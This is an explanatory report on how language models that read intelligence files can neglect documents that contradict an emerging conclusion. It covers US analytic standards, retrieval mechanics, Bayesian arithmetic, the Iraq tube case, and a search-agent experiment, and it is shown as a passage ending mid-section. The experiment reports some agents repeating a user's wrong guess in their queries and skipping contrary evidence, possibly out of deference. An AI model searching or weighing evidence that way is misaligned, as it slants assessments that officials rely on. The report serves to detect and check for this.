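# How language models neglect disconfirming documents in all-source intelligence analysis, and how to check for it

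## What the all-sources standard asks, and how a language model reads a file

All-source analysis is intelligence analysis that combines every kind of reporting on a question, such as intercepted communications, agents' reports, satellite imagery, diplomatic cables and the open press. It usually produces a short written assessment for an official who has to make a decision, with a handful of judgments, a probability for each, and the reasons behind them. US law and policy call for such assessments to rest on all available sources. The rule took its present form in the years after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programs.

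Large language models, AI systems that take in text and produce text in reply, can now do some of the reading behind these assessments. They are attractive because there is so much material to read. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery, was taking in 70,000 new data points a second in 2023, according to *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, a Cipher Brief opinion article arguing that the current standards suit an older world of scarce and secret reporting. No team of people can read that fast, though a data point is not the same as a document. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's analytic service, is using AI to help its analysts manage the growing load, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*.

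In this report, the file is the set of all documents available for one question. A language model can overlook some of the documents in a large file. If those documents mostly contradict its emerging conclusion, the assessment will be slanted, even though nobody asked for that. Whether such an assessment breaks the all-sources rule depends on how one interprets the rule's rather short text.

### The text of the standard

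The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the all-sources standard in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive binds all of the agencies. Its five standards require analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources, and to meet nine "tradecraft" standards on matters such as describing sources, expressing uncertainty and assessing alternative explanations.

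The fourth standard is headed "Based on all available sources of intelligence information" and consists of two sentences. The first is "Analysis should be informed by all relevant information available." The second directs agencies to identify critical gaps in their information and to work with collectors on filling them. ODNI does not define "relevant", "available" or "informed".

ODNI also uses the weaker "should" in the all-sources sentence, but "must" under objectivity, where analysts "must consider alternative perspectives and contrary information". Contrary information comes up once more, under the tradecraft standard on clear argument, which says products should "acknowledge significant supporting and contrary information affecting judgments". For one-sided omission, these two passages matter at least as much as the all-sources sentence, because a model could draw on every kind of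 source in the file and still fail both of them.

When analysts state how likely something is, ODNI also requires them to use one of two sets of seven terms, with each term tied to a percentage band.

| Band | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
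| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts should avoid mixing the two sets, and a product that mixes them must carry a disclaimer. Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which concerns how good the evidence and reasoning are, so they may not use a phrase such as "high confidence" in the same sentence as a likelihood term.

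The bands differ in width: "likely" covers 25 percentage points and "roughly even chance" only 10. A document that should lower a probability from 58 to 50 percent therefore changes the term the official reads, but one that should lower it from 78 to 60 percent does not, because both figures fall within "likely". So omitting a document can make a judgment substantially less accurate without changing its wording.

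### Which version is in force

James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the current text of the directive on 2 January 2015, replacing a 2007 version. Two later amendments, which ODNI labels technical, strengthened the office that hears complaints about analytic objectivity and required annual training. By their own descriptions, neither changes the five standards. *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list maintained by the Federation of American Scientists, gives only the 2015 date.

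Although the directive is long-standing, its status is a little unsettled. The archived official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes it, but under a notice that the community's policies are being reviewed for compliance with "Executive direction". Recent Defense Intelligence Agency guidance, as described by ExecutiveGov, still directs analysts to follow Directive 203. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill, approved in committee by August 2026, that would write the directive into law for all-source products.

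The all-sources requirement does not depend on the directive, because Congress put it into the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. Section 1019 of that act, now the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, requires the Director to make one person or office responsible for ensuring that finished products are, among other things, "based upon all sources of available intelligence". That person or office must review finished products regularly, and each review should cover whether they met that requirement. The National Security Act also requires the Director to have policies "to ensure that analysis is based upon all sources available".

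Congress wrote "all sources" and ODNI wrote "all relevant information", which differ slightly in meaning. An analyst who has read one intercept, one agent's report and one image has used three kinds of source but may have ignored 400 documents. ODNI's wording is harder to satisfy by sampling each kind of source, because it applies to each relevant item.

In December 2025 Congress kept the all-sources duty but changed its oversight. The amended section of the U.S. Code retains the all-sources wording and the reviews, but the Director no longer has to brief Congress each year on what the reviews found. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) added an annual survey of intelligence officers on analytic objectivity, made training on Directive 203 a separate course, and called for a yearly list of products reported to an ombudsman, the official who takes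 complaints about analytic standards. The training and complaint provisions lapse in December 2027.

The survey and the complaint list both depend on someone noticing a problem. That may work fairly well for political pressure, which analysts tend to feel, but it seems a poor way to catch a model's omissions. An analyst who never saw the contrary reports because the software left them out would not know to mention them in a survey or a complaint.

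### What "informed by" leaves open

An analyst can read 600 reports, cite only 25, and still comply fully with the all-sources sentence. It doesn't require every document to appear in the assessment or to receive equal weight. Under the first tradecraft standard, analysts describe the quality of their sources, and ODNI's list of relevant factors includes accuracy, age, possible deception, and the source's access, motive and bias. A report from a known fabricator may deserve no weight, and a two-year-old account of a factory may deserve very little once a newer one has arrived.

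A sensible reading, somewhere in between, is that each relevant document should have had the chance to change the judgment and should have changed it as much as its content warrants. ODNI does not put it this way, but a weaker reading that only required the document to be somewhere in the system would make the standard meaningless, because any agency with a search engine would meet it.

ODNI has analysts apply the standards in a manner appropriate to a product's purpose, sources, customers and production timeline, and timeliness is itself a standard. An analyst with two hours cannot read 600 reports, and nobody would fault her for that. If she has a model that can process all 600 in minutes, one could argue that "informed by all relevant information" can reasonably demand more of her. One could also reply that processing a report is not the same as reading it, so the reports still go unread,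 now by the model as well as the analyst. Much of the evidence on how models handle long files bears on that reply.

Access also limits what counts as "available." Analysts hold different clearances, and a model can draw only on the collections its system has permission to open. A report in a compartment that neither the analyst nor the model can open is a gap in the file, and ODNI's second sentence about gaps covers it. Neglect here concerns documents that were in the file.

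### What the citations cover

The endnotes of an assessment list the sources it relies on, not everything the analyst looked at. ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (January 2015), governs them. It calls for an endnote when the text cites a source directly and when a specific part of the analysis, such as a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level, depends on a source. ODNI wants enough endnotes for readers to judge the quality and scope of the sources, "while avoiding exhaustive source listings".

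Directive 203, Directive 206 and the two statutory sections do not require analysts to list the documents they considered and set aside, or those that nobody opened. Directive 206 allows a second, optional kind of reference for background and further reading, but analysts may not add these "solely to delineate the overall scope of analytic inquiry". This restriction is probably meant to spare busy officials a bibliography. As a result, reviewers cannot rely on the finished product to show how much of the available material was considered.

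The source summary statement, a short account of how strong the sources are as a group, comes closest to being an exception. It should cover which sources matter most and which corroborate or conflict with each other. ODNI "strongly" encourages these statements but does not require them. They also describe the sources a product is based on, so a document that never reached the analyst would not appear in one either.

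A correct set of endnotes does not show whether the model missed contrary evidence. If an agent's report casts doubt on a judgment and the analyst lowers her confidence because of it, her confidence level depends on that report, so the directive requires an endnote. If the model never retrieved the report, no part of the analysis depends on it, and the citations are technically complete without it.

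Section 1019 requires a reviewer to check whether a product drew on all available sources, but the product shows only the sources it used. She therefore needs the file or some account of it. Neither directive prevents such an account. Directive 206 governs what goes into disseminated products, and Directive 203 lets each agency add its own standards, so an agency could require a full record of the file among the working papers. Some agencies may already do so under rules that are not public.

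In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard on citing public and commercial data, including services that run on AI, Federal News Network reported. The bill in the Senate Intelligence Committee report would go further and order a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified. A reader can learn from such a citation or label that a model took part, but not which documents it used. That is hard to establish because of how documents reach the model.

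### Two ways to put a file before a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens. Beyond what it learned in training, the model can use only what fits in this window, including the instructions, the documents and whatever it has written so far. Training is little help with a question about last week's reporting.

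The simplest method is to put the whole file in the model's context window. Software pastes the documents one after another and adds the question. In English, 750 words are roughly 1,000 tokens, so a million-token window holds somewhat fewer than 1,000 reports of that length. This method has no search step that could drop a document.

However, a model may not use everything in its window. In the standard design, each time the model produces a new token, it computes a weight for each earlier one. These weights govern how much each earlier passage contributes to what comes next, so a report in the window can contribute almost nothing. A human analyst who skipped the last hundred pages generally knows that she did, but a model's answer comes with no dependable record of which pages counted. Asking the model doesn't provide one, because its reply is also generated text.

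The other method is retrieval, a search step that picks documents from the file for the model to read. In a common version, software first cuts every document into passages of a few hundred words and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way, ranks the passages by their closeness to it, and copies the top ones, for example the top 20, into the window. Other versions match keywords or combine the two methods. The model then writes its answer from those 20 passages and has no access to the rest. If the file holds 2,000 documents, the answer draws on at most 1 percent of them.

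Retrieval is common because it takes little compute and works on files of any size. But it ranks documents by how close they are to the question, which is only a rough guide to how much they bear on the answer. Suppose the question is whether a foreign navy will put to sea this month. A report that its supply ships are in dry dock until spring bears heavily on the answer, yet it may rank below fifty reports that mention the navy, the sea and this month.

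A search agent is a language model that retrieves documents in several rounds, writing its own queries, choosing which results to open and deciding when to stop. It might search for the navy's exercises, open three of the ten results, learn the name of a port from one of them, search for the port, and continue until it has enough to write. An agent can follow leads that a single search would miss, and a reviewer can inspect the log of its queries and opened documents. But what it looks for next depends on what it has read so far, and it can stop with most of the file unopened. The Senate bill would also have the Director issue guidance on "agentic" AI, the wider class of systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

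Real systems often blend these methods. When a file exceeds the window, a common approach is to split it into batches, have the model summarize each batch, and write the assessment from the summaries. Every document then passes through a window once, but only the information kept in the summaries can reach the final draft.

### Disconfirming documents and neglect

A disconfirming document is one that makes the leading conclusion less likely. The dry-dock report is disconfirming if the leading conclusion is that the navy will sail, but the same report would be confirming if the analyst were leaning towards "the navy will stay in port". Most disconfirming documents shift the odds only a little without refuting the conclusion, so an analyst can weigh one properly and still keep her conclusion.

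Neglect occurs when a relevant document affects the judgment less than its content warrants. Setting aside the fabricator's report is not neglect, because its content warrants no effect. Neglect is selective when it affects disconfirming documents more than confirming ones, whatever the cause. It can be unintended, as when a ranking formula favors reports phrased like the question and the confirming reports are the ones phrased that way. Neglect differs from invention, the better-known failing in which a model makes up a fact or a source, because a report can be slanted by neglect even when every sentence in it is true and properly cited.

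A document can drop out at four points between the file and the reader. The finished text rarely shows where this happened, and the remedies differ. Better search, for instance, doesn't help when the model was given a report and discounted it.

- Not found: the document never enters the context window, because the search did not return it or the agent did not open it.
- Not read: the document is in the window, but its content plays no part in the answer, as can happen to a report deep inside a very long input. The model has processed the tokens, so "read" here means that the content had some influence.
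- Not weighed: the content registers, and the model may even restate it correctly, but it moves the judgment by less than it should.
- Not reported: the document affected the model's working judgment, and the finished assessment leaves it out or shrinks it to a phrase. The official who reads the assessment then forms a view without it, which is the outcome that ODNI's line about acknowledging significant contrary information should prevent.

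## How leaving documents out shifts a judgment

Leaving out a few documents that all favor the same conclusion can shift a judgment much more than leaving out a larger number that favor different ones. We can see why by quantifying how much one report should change an analyst's mind.

### The likelihood ratio

The usual measure of a report's weight as evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report turning up if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of it turning up if the hypothesis is false. The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, takes the case of foreign troops deploying to a border. If an analyst thinks the deployment is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, she multiplies her odds by 2. Odds of war of 1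 to 3, or 25 percent, become 2 to 3, or 40 percent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a document is disconfirming if its ratio is below 1.

Many reports should get a ratio close to 1. In 1967 the CIA replayed the run-up to the Cuban missile crisis with this method, as Zlotnick recounts in *A Theorem for Prediction*. One item, second-hand remarks by Cubans hinting at some new capability by September, received a ratio of 1.5. Because the sourcing was doubtful, it also received a reliability rating of 0.5, which is applied as an exponent and reduced the ratio to about 1.22. Small steps like this add up. In the replay, the odds against Soviet strategic missiles going to Cuba started at ten to one in January 1962, fell to three to one by mid-September, and were even by the end of the first week of October.

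### Thirty reports on one question

Suppose a file holds 30 independent reports on whether a state is preparing an attack, and the analyst starts at odds of 1 to 1. Twenty reports are confirming, and each multiplies the odds by 1.25. Such a report might turn up 50 percent of the time if an attack is coming and 40 percent of the time if it isn't. The other ten are disconfirming and somewhat stronger, so each divides the odds by 1.25 squared, or about 1.56. These changes cancel exactly, so an analyst who uses the whole file ends at 50 percent and writes "roughly even chance".

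If a model misses three of the ten disconfirming reports and uses everything else, the odds are 1.25 to the 6th power, about 3.8 to 1. That is 79 percent, which is "likely" on ODNI's scale. If the model misses a fourth, the odds rise to 1.25 to the 8th power, about 6 to 1 or 86 percent, and the official reads "very likely".

| Confirming reports used (of 20) | Disconfirming reports used (of 10) | Share of file used | Probability of attack | Term |
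|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 100% | 50% | roughly even chance |
| 20 | 9 | 97% | 61% | likely |
| 20 | 7 | 90% | 79% | likely |
| 20 | 6 | 87% | 86% | very likely |
| 14 | 7 | 70% | 50% | roughly even chance |
| 14 | 4 | 60% | 79% | likely |
| 14 | 10 | 80% | 21% | unlikely |

The share of the file that a model uses is a poor guide to the result. A model that uses 90 percent of these reports can wrongly put the probability of an attack at 79 percent, while one that uses 70 percent can get the right answer. In this file, the result depends on the gap between the use rates for confirming and disconfirming reports. A use rate is the share of a given kind of document that has its due effect on the judgment. Using all the confirming reports and 70 percent of the disconfirming ones gives 79 percent, and so does using 70 percent of the confirming reports and 40 percent of the disconfirming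 ones.

In practice, a report's ratio can depend on what the analyst has already read, which the fixed ratios in the example above leave out. Zlotnick describes a large power that has threatened a small neighbor for weeks. By then, troop movements toward the border may look almost as likely under "heavy pressure short of invasion" as under "invasion", so their ratio falls to about 1.

### Random and selective neglect

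Suppose instead that the model uses each report with a probability of 70 percent, whether it is confirming or disconfirming. Logarithms make it easier to follow many runs at once because they turn the multiplications into additions. A report's weight is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is +0.22 for a confirming report and −0.45 for a disconfirming one. The odds become log-odds, and a probability of 50 percent corresponds to log-odds of 0. On average the model uses 14 confirming and seven disconfirming reports, so the average log-odds stay at 0.

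Single runs vary around that average. Each report adds 0.7 × 0.3 × its squared weight to the variance, for a total of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.79, so roughly one run in three falls outside the range from 31 to 69 percent. Random neglect doesn't slant the judgment on average, but an official who receives one assessment from one run may still get a slanted one.

Results vary much more from run to run when reports drop out together. Suppose the ten disconfirming reports are all in one batch of scanned foreign-language pages, and the model again has a 70 percent chance of reading them, but reads either all ten or none. The average log-odds are still 0, but hardly any run comes near 50 percent. If the model uses its average of 14 confirming reports, seven runs in ten come out at about 21 percent and the other three at about 96 percent, "almost certain".

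With selective neglect, a model uses confirming and disconfirming reports at different rates. If it uses confirming reports 90 percent of the time and disconfirming ones 60 percent of the time, its estimates will center on 79 percent no matter how many times the analyst runs it.

Statisticians make a similar distinction for missing data. According to *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), selection bias exists when the chance of recording a value depends on the missing values themselves. If that chance depends only on things already observed, an analyst can correct for it. If a model reading a file of reports tends to skip long ones, a reviewer who knows the length of every report can go back to those. But if it skips reports because of their content, she can't tell how much the omission matters without reading them.

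### The general formula

Let *w* be a document's weight, as defined above, and let *u* be its use: 1 if the document has its full due effect, 0 if it has none, and 0.5 if it moves the judgment half as far as it should. For a file of *N* documents, neglect shifts the log-odds by

sum of (*u* − 1) × *w* = *N* × [covariance of *u* and *w* + (mean *u* − 1) × mean *w*]

The equation holds by algebra, whatever the reason documents drop out. The covariance between use and weight is positive when the documents that get their due effect tend to favor the conclusion, and zero when use is unrelated to direction. Neglect therefore slants a judgment when its cause is related to a document's direction. In the 30-report file the mean weight is 0, so the covariance accounts for the entire shift. When three disconfirming reports are missing, the covariance is about 0.045, and 30 times that is 1.34, the log-odds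 of 79 percent.

The second term matters when the file as a whole favors one side. Suppose the file held only six disconfirming reports alongside the 20 confirming ones. If every report had its full effect, the judgment would be 86 percent, or "very likely". If every report had only 70 percent of its due effect, the judgment would be 78 percent, or "likely". Neglecting both sides equally pulls the judgment back toward the analyst's starting estimate. People do something similar. In University of Michigan experiments that Zlotnick describes, subjects whose own readings of the evidence implied odds of 19 to 1 for war typically gave odds of 2 to 1.

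Use can also be above 1 or below 0. If the model gives a report twice the weight it deserves, the report's use is 2. If the model mistakes a disconfirming report for equally strong confirmation, its use is −1, and the resulting error is twice as large as from leaving the report out.

The formula is closely related to an identity for averages that Xiao-Li Meng (2018) uses in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* to study large data sets. When only part of a population is averaged, the error equals the covariance between a value and whether it was recorded, divided by the share of values recorded. The identity is exact however the data were collected, and the error has the same sign as the covariance.

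Meng applied it to survey data from the 2016 US presidential election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it. Even a correlation that small makes answers from 2.3 million people only about as accurate as answers from a random sample of 400. A system that processes thousands of reports can likewise be badly off if there is a weak correlation between whether it uses a report and which conclusion the report supports, and the volume may make its users more confident than they should be.

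### What ties loss to direction

A search system can favor one conclusion even though it sorts documents by other features, because any of those features can happen to correlate with the conclusion a document supports.

| Feature | How it could slant the 30-report file | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in search results | The confirming reports fill the top 20 places, and the model sees only those | Whoever words the question and chooses the cut-off |
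| Wording | "Attack preparations" matches reports of preparations, but not one about reservists going home for the harvest | Whoever words the question, and the authors of the reports |
| Rarity | Several reports repeat each confirming point, while each contrary point appears only once | Whoever decides what to collect |
| Age | The earlier reports described an exercise, and the search covers only the last month | Whoever chooses the date range |
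| Length | The doubts sit in long technical annexes, and the system cuts documents off after a few pages | Whoever sets the length limit |
| Source type | The doubts come from the foreign press, which the system loads last or not at all | Whoever connects the collections and orders the file |

Some of these choices measurably affect models' answers. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, found that nearly all of the ten search agents they tested adopted a wrong answer more often when the document supporting it came first in the results. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that models' answers can change when only the phrasing of the question changes.

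The direction of the slant depends on the file as well as the tool. A one-month date range that leaves out the doubts in this file might leave out the warnings in another. Meng similarly treats data quality as relative to the study, since the same data can serve one purpose well and another badly. So a system that showed no slant on one question may still show it on another.

### Why the text doesn't reveal intent

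Three managers might each limit a search to the last 90 days for different reasons. The first does it because older reporting is usually stale. The second inherits the setting, notices that it hides several reports of a stalled mobilization, and leaves it alone because her superiors like the result. The third chooses 90 days to hide those reports. The first slant is unintended, the second is tolerated, and the third is exploited. The model receives the same documents in all three cases, so it can produce the same text. The cases differ in what the managers knew and when, and evidence of that would have to come from saved settings, earlier drafts, messages and testimony.

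People can exploit random neglect too. When the model uses each report 70 percent of the time, about one run in six gives the attack a probability above 69 percent. Someone who runs it five times has a better than even chance of getting at least one such draft. If they send that one forward, the official receives a slanted assessment even though the model has no slant on average.

Selection can mislead even a careful reader of true reports. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated scientists testing which of two actions works better, and policymakers who learn from them using Bayes' rule. A propagandist also passes the policymakers only those real findings that favor the worse action. In many of the simulations, the scientists reached the correct conclusion while the policymakers became nearly certain of the wrong one. Weatherall and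 colleagues also found that journalists who try to be fair to both sides can have a similar effect. Policymakers who heard directly from more of the scientists were harder to mislead, which is some reason to give reviewers access to the file itself.

### When reports share a source

The example assumed that the 30 reports were independent. If eight of the 20 confirming reports instead come from one agent repeating one claim, together they should contribute only one factor of 1.25, and the correct probability drops from 50 to 17 percent, or "very unlikely". A model that reads all 30 reports but counts each one separately still arrives at 50 percent, which is badly wrong even though a count of documents read would show no neglect.

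Zlotnick treated several reports of the same event as one unit of evidence, because counting each report separately would give too much weight to heavily reported events. Extra reports affected only the reliability rating.

The effect of an omission also depends on whether the documents share a source. If four disconfirming reports repeat one claim from one source, a model can miss three of them with almost no effect on its judgment, as long as it gives the fourth due weight. Missing three reports from separate sources shifts the judgment far more. A reviewer should therefore count the independent lines of evidence the model left out, as well as the documents.

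Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from one man, code-named Curveball, about mobile biological-weapons plants. He turned out to be a fabricator. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry into the intelligence failure, noted that a steady run of items on one topic in the President's Daily Brief gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

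### The aluminum tubes

The same inquiry documents how human analysts neglected contrary evidence in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programs. In 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but the Department of Energy thought they were poorly suited to that and more likely meant for 81-millimeter rockets. Most agencies sided with the CIA, and the estimate cited the tubes as compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

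The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had published the rockets' dimensions in August 2001, but the Army's two main rocket analysts said they never received its reports and didn't know the dimensions. They advised that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies, which made the CIA more confident in its own view, so the missing reports affected both agencies' judgments. In early September 2002 the CIA also turned down a proposal to obtain the specifications of the Italian rocket on which Iraq had based its own. According to the WMD Commission, it did so because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

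Analysts did see some of the contrary evidence, but wrongly counted it as support for the centrifuge theory. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called this a "cover story" and took it as a further sign of a hidden nuclear program. In the formula, the use of this evidence was negative. The WMD Commission concluded that in some quarters the theory had become impossible to disprove, since analysts read both confirming and contradictory facts as support.

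The estimate included the dissents of the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau on the tubes, so this part of the failure lay mostly in finding and weighing the evidence. The rocket explanation also left some questions open. For instance, the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes made in Iraq while still seeking high-grade ones abroad.

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analytic judgment. The analysts all denied it, and an earlier inquiry by the CIA's ombudsman had found no sign of it either. But the Commission described an atmosphere of impending war in which some analysts sensed that challenges to the accepted view would be unwelcome. Analysts in the CIA's weapons center said their managers rewarded judgments that fit the consensus and discouraged those that didn't. An Energy Department analyst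 denied any pressure but said his department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". The Carnegie Endowment (2005) criticized the Commission for not even mentioning existing claims of pressure, though it allowed that those claims might be wrong.

The WMD Commission's finding relies heavily on analysts' accounts of their own reasoning, which may be weak evidence about a climate they all worked in. The finding is also compatible with a serious slant, because a shared assumption can lead analysts to use contrary reports less often without anyone ordering them to. The Commission needed access to all the documents behind the agencies' judgments, and interviews with hundreds of current and former officials, to reach even this limited finding.

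## Searching the file

Which documents reach the model depends on how the search ranks them and where it cuts off the list.

### How similarity search ranks documents

Similarity search compares lists of numbers produced by an embedding model, usually a fairly small language model. To score a passage, the software multiplies each number in the passage's list by the corresponding number in the question's list, then adds up the products.

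Real lists have hundreds of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. But suppose there were only three, standing roughly for naval matters, departures and ship repairs. The question "Is the navy preparing to go to sea this month?" might become (0.8, 0.6, 0). A report of crews loading stores for a departure might become (0.6, 0.8, 0) and score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The report about the supply ships in dry dock, which matters more to the answer, might become (0.6, 0, 0.8) and score only 0.48.

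The slant comes from the wording of the question. The score doesn't measure whether a passage supports or undermines the hypothesis. An analyst who words a question around a hypothesis describes the events she would expect if it were true. Confirming reports describe those same events, but disconfirming reports often describe something else. A navy that isn't about to sail might have its ships under repair, its crews on leave or its fuel tanks empty, and reports on each of these use different words. If she had asked whether the ships were under repair, the dry-dock report would have ranked near the top.

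Keyword search has the same weakness in a more direct form. The standard formula, BM25, scores a passage by how often the question's words occur in it, giving more weight to rare words.

A limit of 20 excludes the passage in 21st place even if it scores almost as high as the one in 20th. Similarity search also returns the 20 nearest passages when none of them bears on the question, so an analyst looking for signs of a departure never gets the empty result that might make her doubt the hypothesis.

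Relevant passages can fall below the cut-off even on simple questions. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested six embedding models on a standard set of factual questions with 2.7 million passages to search. The best model placed about 75 percent of the relevant passages in its top ten, and the worst placed 41 percent.

### What embedding models prefer

Fayyaz and colleagues also tested which features raise a passage's score. They used Wikipedia articles to build pairs of documents that differed in only one feature, and compared their scores over 250 questions per feature. The models gave higher scores to documents that spelled a name the way the question did, put the relevant sentence first, were short, or repeated the name. For example, a question about "Seyhun" matched a document that used that spelling better than one that called the same man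 "Houshang Seyhoun". This matters for intelligence files, where a foreign name may be spelled several ways, depending on who transcribed it.

In the hardest test, one document repeated the name but lacked the answer, while the other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Eight models gave the higher score to the document with the answer in only 0.4 to 8 percent of pairs. The test was designed to make the models fail, and it doesn't measure how often such pairs occur in a real file. When two documents differed only in whether they contained the answer, most of the models scored the one with the answer higher. Still, the document with the buried answer resembles a common kind of intelligence report, a long cable on several subjects with one sentence that matters. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the unrelated sentences dilute the important one because a single list of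 numbers has to represent them all.

The bias toward early text persists in newer models built for long documents. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, in varying order, and measured how closely the document's embedding matched each article. In both models they tested, the first article was represented best. In documents that mixed languages, English articles were well represented in any position, but later articles in languages such as German were not. An English summary at the top of a page of foreign-language articles could therefore make those articles harder to find. Splitting documents into short passages before embedding them should help, though the one-feature tests suggest that position still matters somewhat within a passage.

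These preferences slant a search only when the contrary reports happen to be the ones that are long, foreign or unusually spelled. Negation is different because a document that denies a claim is disconfirming by its content.

Search tools may rank flat denials poorly, even though "the fleet will not sail" shares nearly all its words with "the fleet will sail". *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) extended a benchmark that measures how many distinct points on a topic appear in the top 20 results, using edited documents that support the negated versions of claims. The share of points covered fell by 21 percent for keyword search and by 23 to 24 percent for two embedding models. A second measure, which also accounts for rank and repetition, fell by 17 percent and 22 to 25 percent respectively. Part of the drop may just reflect having more points to cover in the same 20 places, but the study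 concludes that search tools mostly don't rank the negated documents as they rank the originals.

A simple filter based on negation terms has worked in medicine. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) compared ways of finding research that supports or contradicts a biomedical statement. A basic search with no filter scored 0.109 on contradicting evidence, where 1 is the best possible score. Versions with this filter scored 0.766 with embeddings and 0.750 with keywords. A more elaborate version drew on up to 1,200 candidates but scored only 0.023, probably because its complicated penalty formula lowered the ranking of the contradictions it had found. The filter suits medical papers because they often state negative results explicitly. It would miss the dry-dock report, which contains no negation.

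An agency can check how its own tool handles negation with a test modeled on NevIR, which *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes. Each item has two contrasting questions and two documents, one right for each question. The questions could be "Which ships are ready for sea?" and "Which ships are not ready for sea?" The tool passes an item only if it ranks the documents correctly for both questions, so random guessing would pass 25 percent of items.

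### What a wrong guess does to a search agent

A search agent writes more than one query, but all of them can have the same slant. Xiao and Yu measured this in 1,000 fictional collections of 19 to 29 documents each. Because they had invented the facts, they knew the right answer and which documents supported it, and the models could not answer from memory.

The experiment most similar to checking an analyst's working hypothesis used 200 of these collections. A typical question was who wrote a certain work. Three first-hand records from the time supported the right author, three later records supported a wrong one, and the other documents were unrelated. Each agent could make eight tool calls, counting both searches and documents opened. In one version, the user only asked the question. In the other, the user also guessed the wrong author, said they were unsure, and asked the agent to check.

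Nine models gave usable results. In the table, "found" means at least one disconfirming document appeared in the search results, and "opened" means the agent opened at least one. The last column gives the change in accuracy when Xiao and Yu left the wrong guess in place but told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis.

| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong guess (points) | Drop in runs that found a disconfirming document | Drop in runs that opened one | Change in accuracy from the instruction |
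|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | +30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | not tested |

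The two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, went wrong mostly while searching. Luna found a disconfirming document in 76 percent of runs without a guess, but in only 20.5 percent with one. This happened because the share of its queries containing the wrong author's name rose from 14 to 79 percent, and most of its result pages then favored that author. Qwen3-Next still found disconfirming documents in most runs but opened them much less often. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax mostly opened them but still got the answer wrong because they weighed the evidence badly, a problem that needs a different remedy.

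Xiao and Yu detected no loss for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, even though Opus 5 also put the wrong name into more of its queries (29 percent instead of 16). So an agent can search for the suspected answer and still notice that it is wrong, provided it also searches for other things.

These results come from an artificial setting. The median document had 17 or 18 words, and the search tool matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name brought up documents containing that name. As a result, Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna and Sol preferred supporting evidence or just repeated the user's words in their searches. Similarity search or better query wording might fix repetition, but a real preference for supporting evidence would probably persist despite either change. Agents may also have deferred to the user, since their own guesses had smaller and less consistent effects. A nine-word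 preview of each result could also reveal the answer before the agent opened anything, so the list of opened documents is an imperfect record of what the agent had seen.

### Telling the agent to look for contrary evidence

In the same experiment, telling agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis nearly eliminated Sol's loss and recovered about two-thirds of Luna's. Disconfirming documents also appeared in their search results much more often.

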